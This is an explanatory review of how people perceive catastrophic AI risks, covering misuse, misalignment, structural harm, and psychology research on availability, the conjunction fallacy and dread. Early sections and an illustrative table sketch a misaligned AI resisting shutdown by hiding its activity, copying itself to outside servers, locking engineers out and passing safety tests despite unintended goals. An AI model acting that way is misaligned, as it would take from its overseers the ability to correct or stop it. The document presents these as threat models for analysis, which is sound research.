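# Which catastrophic AI scenarios persuade people, and whether vivid ones distort risk priorities

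## Misuse, misalignment and what it means to distort priorities

Warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe fall into a few groups. In one, people use AI to hurt other people. In another, an AI system acts against the wishes of those who built it. In a third, people gradually hand over decisions to AI, without any attack, until they cannot take them back. Scientists, company executives, campaigners and novelists have issued such warnings, and governments have to weigh them when they decide what to regulate and fund.

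Anyone who wants to warn the public about AI has to choose which of these scenarios to describe. A scenario that people can easily picture might win support for AI safety in general. It might also draw money and attention away from a larger danger that is harder to picture. Researchers have evidence on both possibilities, but it is easy to misread without clear definitions of "persuade" and "distort".

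### The scenarios

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to hurt others, such as in a cyberattack or with a biological weapon. For example, an attacker with little laboratory training who wants to start an epidemic could ask an AI system how to grow a virus, describe what went wrong when his culture died, and get the kind of advice an experienced colleague would give. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, notes that general-purpose systems can supply laboratory instructions and troubleshoot procedures. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Experts still dispute how much such help adds to the danger, since an attacker would also need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill.

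*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Developers train modern systems on data and feedback rather than writing in their goals line by line, so what a system learns can differ from what they meant. In one example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot.

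That failure hurts nobody, but a catastrophic version would require a far more capable system. Suppose a company puts such a system in charge of its logistics, and the managers notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal and try to shut it down. A shutdown would keep the system from achieving that goal, so if it plans ahead, it would have a reason to hide its activity, copy itself elsewhere or lock the managers out. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends the more general argument that a capable system may seek power and resources whatever its goal, because they help with nearly any goal. If people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems, the result is *loss of control*, a phrase that pollsters often use for the outcome of misalignment. Some experts think loss of control is implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

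In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish misuse, where the adversary is the user, from misalignment, where the adversary is the AI system. To prevent misuse, a developer tries to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. To guard against misalignment, the developer also has to treat the system itself as an insider who may not deserve trust. Shah and colleagues say the categories overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

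Some harms occur without an adversary. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call these harms structural and give the example of European railways in 1914. On one reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped spread the war even though nobody misused the trains and they ran as designed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to AI. People influence economies and states partly through votes and purchases, and partly because economies and states need their labour. If AI does the work, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each firm or ministry that hands a decision to AI may be acting sensibly, but together these decisions may still produce a society that people can no longer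 steer.

Concentrated power can fall into more than one of these categories. It can come about through drift, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, or a small group can seize it with the help of an obedient system, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count as misuse. They also argue that some techniques that reduce misalignment plausibly make misuse easier, because a well-aligned system does what its operators want, even if they want to rule everyone else.

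### Vividness and type of risk

A writer can present any of these scenarios in plain or colourful language. Psychologists use the term *vividness* for how concrete, detailed, emotional and easy to picture a message is. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) uses Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross's definition of vivid information as information that stirs emotion, calls up images and feels close in time or space. Experimenters vary vividness by adding photographs, swapping abstract words for concrete ones, or replacing statistics with one person's story.

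Vivid detail doesn't necessarily add evidence. Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, wrote several versions of a warning about alcohol. The plain version argued that drinking slows reactions and so makes accidents more likely. A vivid version made the same argument but used the phrase "bloody, bone-crushing accidents".

AI warnings allow the same exercise. The wording in this table is invented.

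| Scenario | Abstract version | Concrete version |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | AI may reduce the expertise that a biological attack requires. | A man in a rented flat asks a chatbot why his culture died. Three weeks later the local hospital runs out of beds. |
| Misalignment | Advanced systems may pursue goals that their developers did not intend. | The engineers type the shutdown command at 2 a.m. The screen shows that their passwords no longer work. |
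| Structural harm | Human influence over institutions may erode. | The council wants to overrule the budget software, and finds that nobody on the staff still knows how to draw up a budget. |

In public debate, though, misuse is usually described more concretely than misalignment. Audiences can easily picture a poisoner and his victims. Journalists also have past cases of misuse to describe, but none of a full loss of control. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) places misuse and criminal risks among those already more pronounced in actual incidents.

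This habit makes research hard to interpret. If a story about a terrorist persuades an audience more than a paragraph about unintended goals, the difference may come from the subject or from the storytelling. The audience may also have noticed that one warning has better evidence, which would be a good reason to find it more convincing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the evidence is robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in computer security, while researchers rely more on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future abilities. To isolate the effect of vividness, an experimenter would have to write both scenarios in both styles and hold the evidence constant.

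### Four things "persuade" can mean

A persuasive message may change how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is, how much they worry about it, how they rank it against other problems, or how much they support some action. Any of these can change without the others, though campaigners often speak as if they moved together.

People's estimates of a risk can easily differ from how much they worry about it. *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* (Ferrer, Klein and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a brain tumour. Most people would agree that their chance of getting one is tiny, but some are afraid of it anyway. They may also have a gut feeling of vulnerability, which Ferrer and colleagues treat as distinct from both the fear and the estimate. With AI, the reverse can happen, as when someone reads a careful argument and raises their estimate of a catastrophe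 from 1% to 5% without becoming more worried.

Political scientists use the word *salience* for how high an issue ranks among the problems that a person or government is attending to. They commonly measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, objects that the answers mix up how much people care about an issue with how badly they think it is going. An issue's rank also depends on what else is going on. In a recession, AI could drop down the list without anyone worrying about it less. Worry about AI could also double from a low base while every respondent still named prices or health care.

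Support for action is even less closely tied to how likely or frightening people find a risk. A voter may think an AI takeover very unlikely but back a law that makes developers test for it, because the tests look cheap. Another may be terrified of a takeover but oppose the law because they distrust the government that would enforce it. Even broad support may achieve little if few people put the issue first. The political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for Good Authority (2024), give the examples of gun control and legal immigration reform in the United States, which majorities favour in polls but smaller, more motivated groups fight.

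Suppose a health official explains in a radio interview that firms selling synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences at modest cost. A listener who already gave a biological attack a 2% chance, and already worried about it a little, now wants a law to make the checks compulsory. Her estimate, her level of worry and her list of national problems have not changed. A thriller about the same attack might instead have frightened her for a week without giving her an opinion on the law.

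### When a shift in attention is a distortion

To *distort* priorities is to shift the relative priority of risks in a way that evidence about their likelihood, severity or tractability does not warrant. Tractability is how far action can help. A rough formula puts the three together:

priority = probability × severity × share of the harm that action could prevent

The first two terms are standard. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the risk-management standard ISO 31000 as advising organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and divide their effort in proportion. The last term matters because effort spent on a danger that nobody can reduce is wasted. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge AI risks both with and without practical precautions in place, and the gap between the two judgements is one rough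 guide to this term.

Suppose risk A has a 2% chance of killing 10 million people, and action could prevent 30% of the harm. Its priority is 0.02 × 10 million × 0.3, or 60,000 expected deaths averted. Risk B has a 1% chance of killing 40 million, and action could prevent 45% of the harm, which gives 180,000. B therefore deserves three times the attention, although A is twice as likely. A parliamentary committee with 100 hours has divided them correctly, giving 25 to A and 75 to B. Then, after hearing a gripping story about A that contains no new evidence, the committee doubles A's hours to 50.

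| Case | Hours on A | Hours on B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the story | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| After, if the total stays at 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After, if the total grows and B keeps its hours | 50 | 75 | 40% |
| After, if interest spreads to B as well | 50 | 150 | 25% |

If the total is fixed, B loses a third of its hours. This is *crowding out*, in which attention to one risk reduces the concern or resources that go to another. If the total grows and B keeps its 75 hours, the balance is still wrong by the formula, but B has lost nothing. A critic can argue that the extra 25 hours would have done more good if the committee had split them as before, and a campaigner can reply that without the story the committee would not have spent those hours. If interest spreads to B in proportion, there is no distortion. Only experiments and records of real attention can settle which case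 resembles the debate about AI. The same question arises when catastrophes compete for attention with *immediate harms*, the misinformation, bias, fraud and lost jobs that are already under way.

A story with no evidence in it can also improve priorities by accident, if the risk it describes was neglected to begin with. If the committee had started with 10 hours on A and 90 on B, doubling A's hours within the same total would have produced 20 and 80, which is closer to the right split.

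All of this assumes that somebody knows the right numbers. Suppose a committee member accepts every other figure but thinks B has a 0.1% chance of happening. On those figures, B's priority falls to 18,000, A deserves about 77 of the 100 hours, and the story that seemed to distort the committee's priorities has moved them in the right direction. Calling a shift in priorities a distortion therefore requires a standard to judge it against, and the obvious standards have faults. Counts of past incidents give more weight to misuse and are of little use for estimating the risk of a disaster that would happen only once. Experts disagree widely about the probabilities. Since the 1980s, scholars of risk perception have made the related objection that anyone who accuses the public of overreacting is claiming to know the correct reaction, and the public may have no particular reason to trust the accuser.

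Judgments of severity depend on values as well as facts. *Catastrophic risk* is a chance of harm on a very large scale, and the threshold varies by study. Saeri and colleagues used, among other measures, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. *Existential risk* is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who count future generations will rate extinction as far more severe than people who count only those now alive, and evidence will not settle that disagreement.

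### What each kind of evidence can answer

To show that a warning distorts priorities, a researcher has to measure how it shifts them and compare that shift with a defensible standard. Most research does only one of these.

| Evidence | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory psychology | Whether vivid examples, dread or stories change judgements of risk | Whether the effect carries over to AI |
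| Opinion polls | How many people worry about each AI risk, and how AI ranks among other problems | What made them worry |
| Randomised experiments, in which chance decides who sees which message | Whether a given AI warning changes beliefs, concern or support | Whether the change survives outside the study |
| Message ranking tests and focus groups | Which arguments people say they find convincing | Whether those arguments change anyone's mind |
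| Reactions to films, books and real incidents | Whether opinion moved after something that many people noticed | Whether that event moved it |
| Studies of policymakers | Which risks officials discuss and act on | Whether a vivid warning was the reason |
| Expert risk estimates | How specialists would order the risks | Whether the specialists are right |

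## Laboratory studies of vivid examples and judged probability

There are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate the probability of one. Psychologists have spent half a century studying how people judge probabilities without such a record. Their classic experiments predate the public debate about AI and deal with lists of names, elections, illnesses and wars. Campaigners and their critics base much of what they believe about vivid warnings on these experiments, some of which have held up better than others.

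### How ease becomes a probability

In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a shortcut that people use when they have no statistics. The shortcut, called availability, is to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Suppose a man wonders whether a couple he knows will divorce. He searches his memory for similar couples. If divorces come to mind quickly, he takes this as a sign that divorce is common among such couples and gives it a high probability. He doesn't have to count the cases, or even recall them, as long as he senses that he could recall them easily.

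People are good at sensing this. In one study, participants had seven seconds to guess how many words they could make in two minutes from a grid of nine letters. Across 16 grids, the average guesses had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of words people produced, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things tend to be easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples memorable. Tversky and Kahneman played participants a recording of 39 names, for example 19 famous women mixed with 20 less famous men. Afterwards, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly said that the sex with the famous names had more names on the list. In a better-known study, most participants thought that letters such as K appear more often at the start of a word than in third place, supposedly because people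 find it easier to search their memory by first letter. But when Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested the idea in German in 1998, people's estimates roughly followed the true letter frequencies.

How easy recall feels is also hard to separate from how much a person recalls, so experimenters ask some people for a few examples and others for many. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) had participants recall either 4 or 12 childhood events. Those who recalled 12 had more memories to go on but tended to rate their childhood memory as worse, apparently because the task had felt hard. Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson pooled 263 studies of this type in 2018 and found a medium-sized average effect. They estimated that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, inflated the effect by up to a third, and that felt ease explained only a third to a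 half of it.

The number of examples people recall sometimes affects their judgment of risk more than how easily they recall them. Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk*, asked 143 people to think of fewer or more people in their social networks who had died, and those who thought of more gave higher estimates of mortality. So if a campaigner asks an audience to list ten ways AI could go wrong, the length of the list may alarm them, or the difficulty of finishing it may reassure them.

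When an event has never happened, people have no past cases to recall. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people instead try to imagine a story that leads from the present to the event, judging the event probable if a compelling story comes to mind and impossible or nearly so if none does. They also suspected that one strong story makes it harder to think of others with different endings. These ideas were speculative, since all ten of their studies used questions with a known right answer. For unique events they relied on everyday examples, such as a moviegoer who leaves a film about an accidental nuclear war thinking that such a war is more likely than before.

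Availability can also make people too calm. The geographer Robert Kates, whose work Tversky and Kahneman cite, found that people who managed land on flood plains seemed to worry about losses only up to the size of recent floods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, applied such findings to human extinction in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008). He argued that people who have lived through only small disasters may treat them as the upper limit of what can happen. By this argument, people could be too calm about losing control of AI because it has not happened before.

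### Causes of death and newspaper coverage

The most famous evidence that availability affects how people judge real risks comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). The researchers arranged 41 causes of death in the United States into 106 pairs and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, which cause in each pair killed more people and by what factor. They regarded the League members as some of the best-informed citizens in town.

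Both groups could generally pick the deadlier of two causes when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but some of their mistakes were large.

| Deadlier cause | Less deadly cause | True ratio | Students who chose correctly | League members who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Homicide | 1.3 | 32% | 30% |
| Stroke | All accidents | 1.85 | 20% | 23% |
| All disease | All accidents | 15.4 | 57% | 79% |
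| Asthma | Tornado | 20.9 | 42% | 68% |
| Lightning | Botulism | 52 | 37% | 45% |

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. This pattern provides little evidence about vividness, since people who are unsure tend to give middling answers. People also seemed to overestimate sensational causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, compared with quiet ones, such as diabetes and stroke. In a later experiment, the researchers told participants about these biases and asked them to avoid them, but their estimates did not improve.

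Newspaper coverage was an obvious possible cause. The local daily that the researchers examined ran 9.6 times as many reports of homicide as of suicide and gave homicide 15 times as much space, although suicide killed more people. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic (1979) then studied two other newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. They counted about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases combined, although disease killed about 92 times as many people by the 1978 figures. The homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long.

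News coverage still overrepresents violent deaths. Our World in Data, a research site, compared American deaths in 2023 with that year's online articles from three large outlets. According to figures on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, homicide's share of coverage in *The New York Times* was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times its share.

Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, points out that nobody had used the original data to formally test whether skewed coverage produces skewed beliefs, although textbooks have drawn that conclusion for decades. He searched for studies that had repeated the exercise with both estimates and a measure of coverage, and found one from Germany and one from Switzerland. In each dataset, he ranked the causes by true frequency, coverage and estimated frequency, then checked whether dramatic causes ranked too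 high.

Dramatic causes of death ranked too high in media coverage in all three countries. They ranked too high in people's estimates only in the original American study, where the data favoured a bias towards dramatic causes by about 8 to 1. The German and Swiss data each favoured no bias by about 5 to 1, and the three studies together favoured no bias by about 7 to 1. When Pachur added eight datasets that had estimates but no measure of coverage, the overall result still leaned towards no bias but was inconclusive. Ranks are also a blunt measure, because a person could greatly overestimate deaths from tornadoes without changing where tornadoes rank.

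The best predictor of people's estimates was how many deaths from each cause they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. Pachur infers that people rely on remembered cases but discount those they know only from the media. This suggests that gripping news stories don't automatically distort the public's beliefs about risk.

This reassurance may not extend to AI catastrophes, though. Someone who reads a lot about murder can still notice that several relatives died of heart disease and none were murdered. But no one has lost a relative to an AI takeover, and hardly anyone knows a victim of a biological attack. Without cases from their own lives to draw on, people may rely more on news and fiction. Pachur also tested only estimates of frequency, and he notes that coverage may still affect how much people worry.

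### Imagining an event

Researchers have tested more directly how stories affect the judged probability of unique events, by asking people to picture an outcome and then judge its chances. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Also asking some students to explain the imagined result made no further difference.

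A second experiment had more mixed results. Carroll asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, one of the sport's prestigious post-season matches, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's win–loss record.

Koehler (1991) reviewed this literature in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and concluded that imagining or explaining a possibility generally makes people more confident in it. He argued that people temporarily assume the possibility is true and judge how well it fits what they know, and that they consider the alternatives less carefully while doing so. If he is right, any task that makes people treat a catastrophe as real for a few minutes could raise their estimate of its probability, even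 if it is described in plain language.

In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested what happens when an outcome is hard to picture. They told students about an illness supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students read about symptoms that are easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles. Others read about vaguer ones, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Within each group, some only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the illness.

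Students who imagined symptoms that were easy to picture thought they were more likely to catch the illness than students who had only read about them. When the symptoms were hard to picture, the effect reversed, and students who tried to imagine them thought they were *less* likely to catch the illness. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that they would not catch it.

The same thing could happen with abstract warnings about misalignment. Someone who hears that "advanced systems may pursue unintended goals" might try to picture this, fail, and end up less worried than if they had never tried. A warning about a man growing a virus in a rented flat would not have this problem. Still, this is an extrapolation from one fairly small study of an invented illness, and its participants were told to imagine the symptoms, whereas most people read a warning and move on. If the illness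 result does apply to AI warnings, it is a reason to describe misalignment as concretely as misuse.

### Why added detail lowers the probability

A detailed story can't be more probable than any single event in it. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman ran in 1982 with 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and completely suspend relations with the United States that year.

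The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension. These can't both be right. Every future that contains an invasion and a suspension also contains a suspension, so the combination can't be the more likely of the two. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy*. In symbols:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A)

The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, and a story that included a cause felt more likely to them than the outcome alone.

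A longer story about AI has the same problem. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each is the chance of a step happening given that the earlier steps have already happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a system that can run long projects alone | 80% | 80% |
| The system has a goal that its developers did not intend | 50% | 40% |
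| The system passes the company's safety tests anyway | 40% | 16% |
| It copies itself to outside servers | 30% | 4.8% |
| Nobody manages to shut down the copies | 50% | 2.4% |

No single step looks far-fetched, but the whole story has a probability of only 2.4%. If the writer adds that the servers are in Iceland, and that detail has a 5% chance of being true, the probability falls to 0.12%. Yet the reader may find the story more convincing because they can now picture a place. In his 2007 essay *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advises readers to feel each added detail as a burden and to ask what evidence supports it on its own.

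However, the forecasters who read about Poland may have overestimated the probability, or those who did not may have underestimated it because they failed to think of an invasion or any other reason for a break. Since different people answered the two questions, the experiment cannot show which group was further from a sensible estimate.

The second explanation matters for AI. Suppose a woman gives an AI takeover a probability near zero because she can't see how software could get out of a data centre. She then reads a five-step story about how it could. If the steps are plausible, she has learned something and should raise her estimate of a takeover, even though the story itself will almost certainly not come true. Someone who already knew several ways a takeover could happen learns much less from the same story and should barely change their estimate.

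One unlikely story is also no reason to dismiss a whole category of risk. Suppose a takeover could happen by 15 other routes, each with a 1% chance, and no two routes can happen together. The total probability of a takeover is then 17.4%, and ruling out the five-step story would only reduce it to 15%. A detailed month-by-month scenario such as *AI 2027* can therefore be very unlikely as written even if the general outcome it describes is not. But the total depends on how many of the routes are really separate. If they all require a system with an unintended goal, evidence against that step lowers the probability of every route.

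People seem to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which participants chose between bets. Most preferred a bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which had a 48% chance of winning, to a simple bet with a 50% chance. Most also preferred the simple bet to one on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which had a 52% chance. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky applied this to global risks. By that reasoning, an audience could believe too strongly in one elaborate AI catastrophe and still underestimate the total danger from all the others.

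### Splitting a risk into parts

In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a theory that covers many of these results. In their *support theory*, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has a level of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it feels. The judged probability that A rather than B will happen is:

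P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B. Suppose that, for one listener, "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "AI causes no catastrophe" has a support of 9. Her estimate of the probability of a catastrophe is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. A speaker then replaces the general phrase with "a terrorist uses AI to make a virus, an AI system escapes its developers' control, or AI causes a catastrophe in some other way". The new phrase covers the same events, but its parts bring to mind possibilities she had not considered, and their support adds up to 1.5. Her estimate rises to 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 9), or about 14%.

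Tversky and Koehler called this *unpacking*. It also works in the other direction. If a sceptic lists ways things could turn out fine, such as better safety tests, slower progress and stricter laws, the support for "no catastrophe" might rise to 13, which would lower the listener's estimate back to about 10%.

Unpacking a category into its parts can make estimates more or less accurate. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated on average that 58% of American deaths were due to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. That was closer to the true share, which was about 92% according to Lichtenstein and colleagues' figures. But unpacking also raised the estimate for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%, further from the true share of about 8%.

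The effect may extend to what people will pay for protection. Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight to London. On average, people offered cover against death from "any act of terrorism" would pay $14.12, while those offered cover against death for "any reason" would pay $12.03. The second policy covers everything the first does, so it can't be worth less. The word "terrorism" may have made a fatal flight easier to imagine, or it may have evoked more dread, the gut fear attached to some hazards. The amounts people would pay don't show which. In either case, a government might get more support if it asked voters to fund protection against "AI-assisted terrorism" than if it asked them to fund protection against every kind of AI catastrophe.

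Steven Sloman and colleagues also found in 2004 that listing atypical examples of a category can make people judge it less probable. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease". The listed diseases seem to have drawn their attention away from more typical ones, such as heart disease. An advocate who illustrates the dangers of AI with the least plausible catastrophes may therefore be less persuasive than one who gives no examples.

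Expertise does not protect people from these effects. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, including the break-up of Canada. Organisations often use such exercises to get people to consider possibilities they would otherwise ignore. The specialists did become more open to other possibilities, but they raised their estimates for so many outcomes that the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The effect was stronger among the flexible thinkers he called foxes, who were generally his better forecasters, than among the hedgehogs, who tended to explain everything with one big idea. Foxes were readier to take each new scenario seriously and had trouble lowering their estimates for the others to compensate.

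## Laboratory studies of dread and storytelling

Two people can assign a catastrophe the same probability but fear it to very different degrees. Some psychologists explain this by features of the hazard, such as whether anyone can control it. Others study the message, testing whether a story, a gory detail or a named victim makes an argument more persuasive. Both lines of research produced famous findings, but several of the effects shrank or disappeared when other teams repeated the studies.

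### Dread and the unknown

Members of the public often rank risks differently from experts. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic reported how several groups ranked the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, while the League members ranked them 22nd. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths, so the public must have been responding to something else as well.

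Slovic and his colleagues used what they called the psychometric method to study how people perceive risk. Participants rate each hazard on many scales, such as how well people can control it, how many people it could kill at once and how well scientists understand it. The researchers average the ratings and use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find scales that rise and fall together. For example, people tend to rate the same hazards as uncontrollable, deadly and catastrophic, so a single score can summarize all three scales.

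Two factors explained most of the variation in people's ratings of 81 hazards on 18 scales. Slovic called one *dread*, which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other, *unknown*, covers hazards that seem new, invisible, slow to cause harm and poorly understood. Dread mattered more, and the higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

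Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, used this method to compare generative AI with six other digital hazards. They asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate each hazard on nine seven-point scales, five for dread and four for the unknown. The dread scales covered lack of control, the number of people exposed, terror, deadliness and involuntary exposure. AI's average score across these five was about 4.4.

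The workers rated generative AI the most unknown of the seven hazards, at 4.50, followed by sharing information on social media at 3.56. It ranked fourth on dread, behind malware and two kinds of online theft. But they rated its overall risk at 3.94, lower than anything except browsing the internet, while stolen passwords and other credentials got 6.34. Workers who dreaded AI more also tended to rate it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47. How unknown they found it had almost no correlation with how risky they rated it (−0.05). So telling people that AI is new and that nobody fully understands it may not frighten them much. However, the questionnaire defined generative AI with examples such as ChatGPT, so the workers were probably not thinking of an AI takeover.

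Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked about catastrophes in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, but they did not measure dread. They had 1,100 people in Germany each rate 15 of 71 short statements about what AI will do within ten years. The scores below run from −100 to +100 and are not percentages of people.

| "In 10 years, AI…" | Perceived risk | Expected to happen |
|---|---|---|
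| is misused by criminals | 68.4 | 67.7 |
| determines warfare | 66.4 | 23.8 |
| administers justice in legal matters | 64.6 | −28.7 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57.2 | 18.1 |
| destroys humanity | 42.3 | −19.8 |
| considers humans as a threat | 39.3 | −11.6 |

People rated misuse by criminals as the riskiest of all 71 statements, yet they rated AI destroying humanity as less risky than AI acting as a judge. Low expectations can't explain that gap, because although people didn't expect AI to destroy humanity, they expected AI judges even less. Respondents rated how risky each development was for them personally, and they may have given quick impressions rather than weighing up the harm. The wording may matter too, since "misused by criminals" names a wrongdoer, while "can no longer be controlled" doesn't specify what harm would follow.

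The same respondents chose one main aim for AI governance. Human control and supervision got 45.3%, and transparency came second with 13.0%. Robustness and security, the option closest to stopping criminals, got 4.7%. The risk people rate highest may therefore not be the one they most want governments to work on.

People also seem to think of misuse and general catastrophe as different kinds of danger. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compares how American voters and AI experts rated 18 scenarios. In both groups, severity ratings fell into clusters, with misuse such as terrorist attacks in one and catastrophes such as the collapse of civilisation in another. The voters also thought the scenarios were more likely than the experts did.

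Later evidence does not fully support Slovic's two factors. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI, on nine of the usual scales. The dominant factor resembled dread and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second factor explained only slightly more variation than the third, fourth or fifth. Some of the scales meant to measure the unknown, such as how new a risk is, were at least as closely related to the first factor as to the second.

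Researchers also disagree about how much the method explains. In Hussain and colleagues' data, the nine scales predicted about 82% of the variation in perceived risk. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that the model leaves most of the variation unexplained. They can both be right, because averaging over many people cancels out individual differences and makes average ratings easier to predict than individual ones. Among individual workers in the Italian study, dread had a correlation of 0.47 with how risky they thought generative AI was, so it accounted for only about 22% of the variation. A campaigner can therefore use a scenario's dread score to guess how risky an average audience will find it, but the score is a much weaker guide to any one listener's view.

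### What frightened people do

Dread can change behaviour as well as ratings. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that Americans' fear of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to 1,595 extra deaths on the roads within a year. That is about six times the number of people who died aboard the four planes (256).

Airline travel in the last three months of 2001 was 12% to 20% lower than a year earlier. Traffic on rural interstate highways, where Americans do much of their long-distance driving, was 5.2% higher, compared with a rise of about 1% before the September 11 attacks. In each of the 12 months after the attacks, the number of fatal crashes exceeded the average for 1996 to 2000. Gigerenzer subtracted nine crashes a month, because 2001 had already been running slightly above that average, and was left with 1,505 extra crashes, or 1,595 deaths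 at 1.06 deaths per crash.

If he is right, fear distorted people's priorities in a case where good statistics were available to judge those priorities. He cites a comparison in which driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight.

Critics doubted that people had switched from planes to cars after the September 11 attacks. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, describe a 2009 challenge by Su, Tran and colleagues. American driving had long been growing by an average of 2.91% a year, so the 2.9% increase in total driving after the attacks was not unusual. Su and colleagues found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where alcohol and drug citations had increased significantly but driving had not. They concluded that stress had made people drive worse. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*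 raises another possible problem, the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from population totals.

Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. Monthly driving per inhabitant rose by 27.2 miles after the attacks, compared with an average of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Deaths rose more in states where driving rose more, and being close to New York made no difference. This answers much of the criticism, although nobody has a record of which drivers would otherwise have flown.

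Attacks elsewhere had different results. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more and road deaths did not rise. After the 2005 London bombings, Ayton and colleagues found that Underground journeys were 7.1% below the expected number and cycling was 10.6% above it. In the second half of that year, 214 more cyclists than expected were hurt or killed. Car casualties did not increase, perhaps because few people who work in central London drive there.

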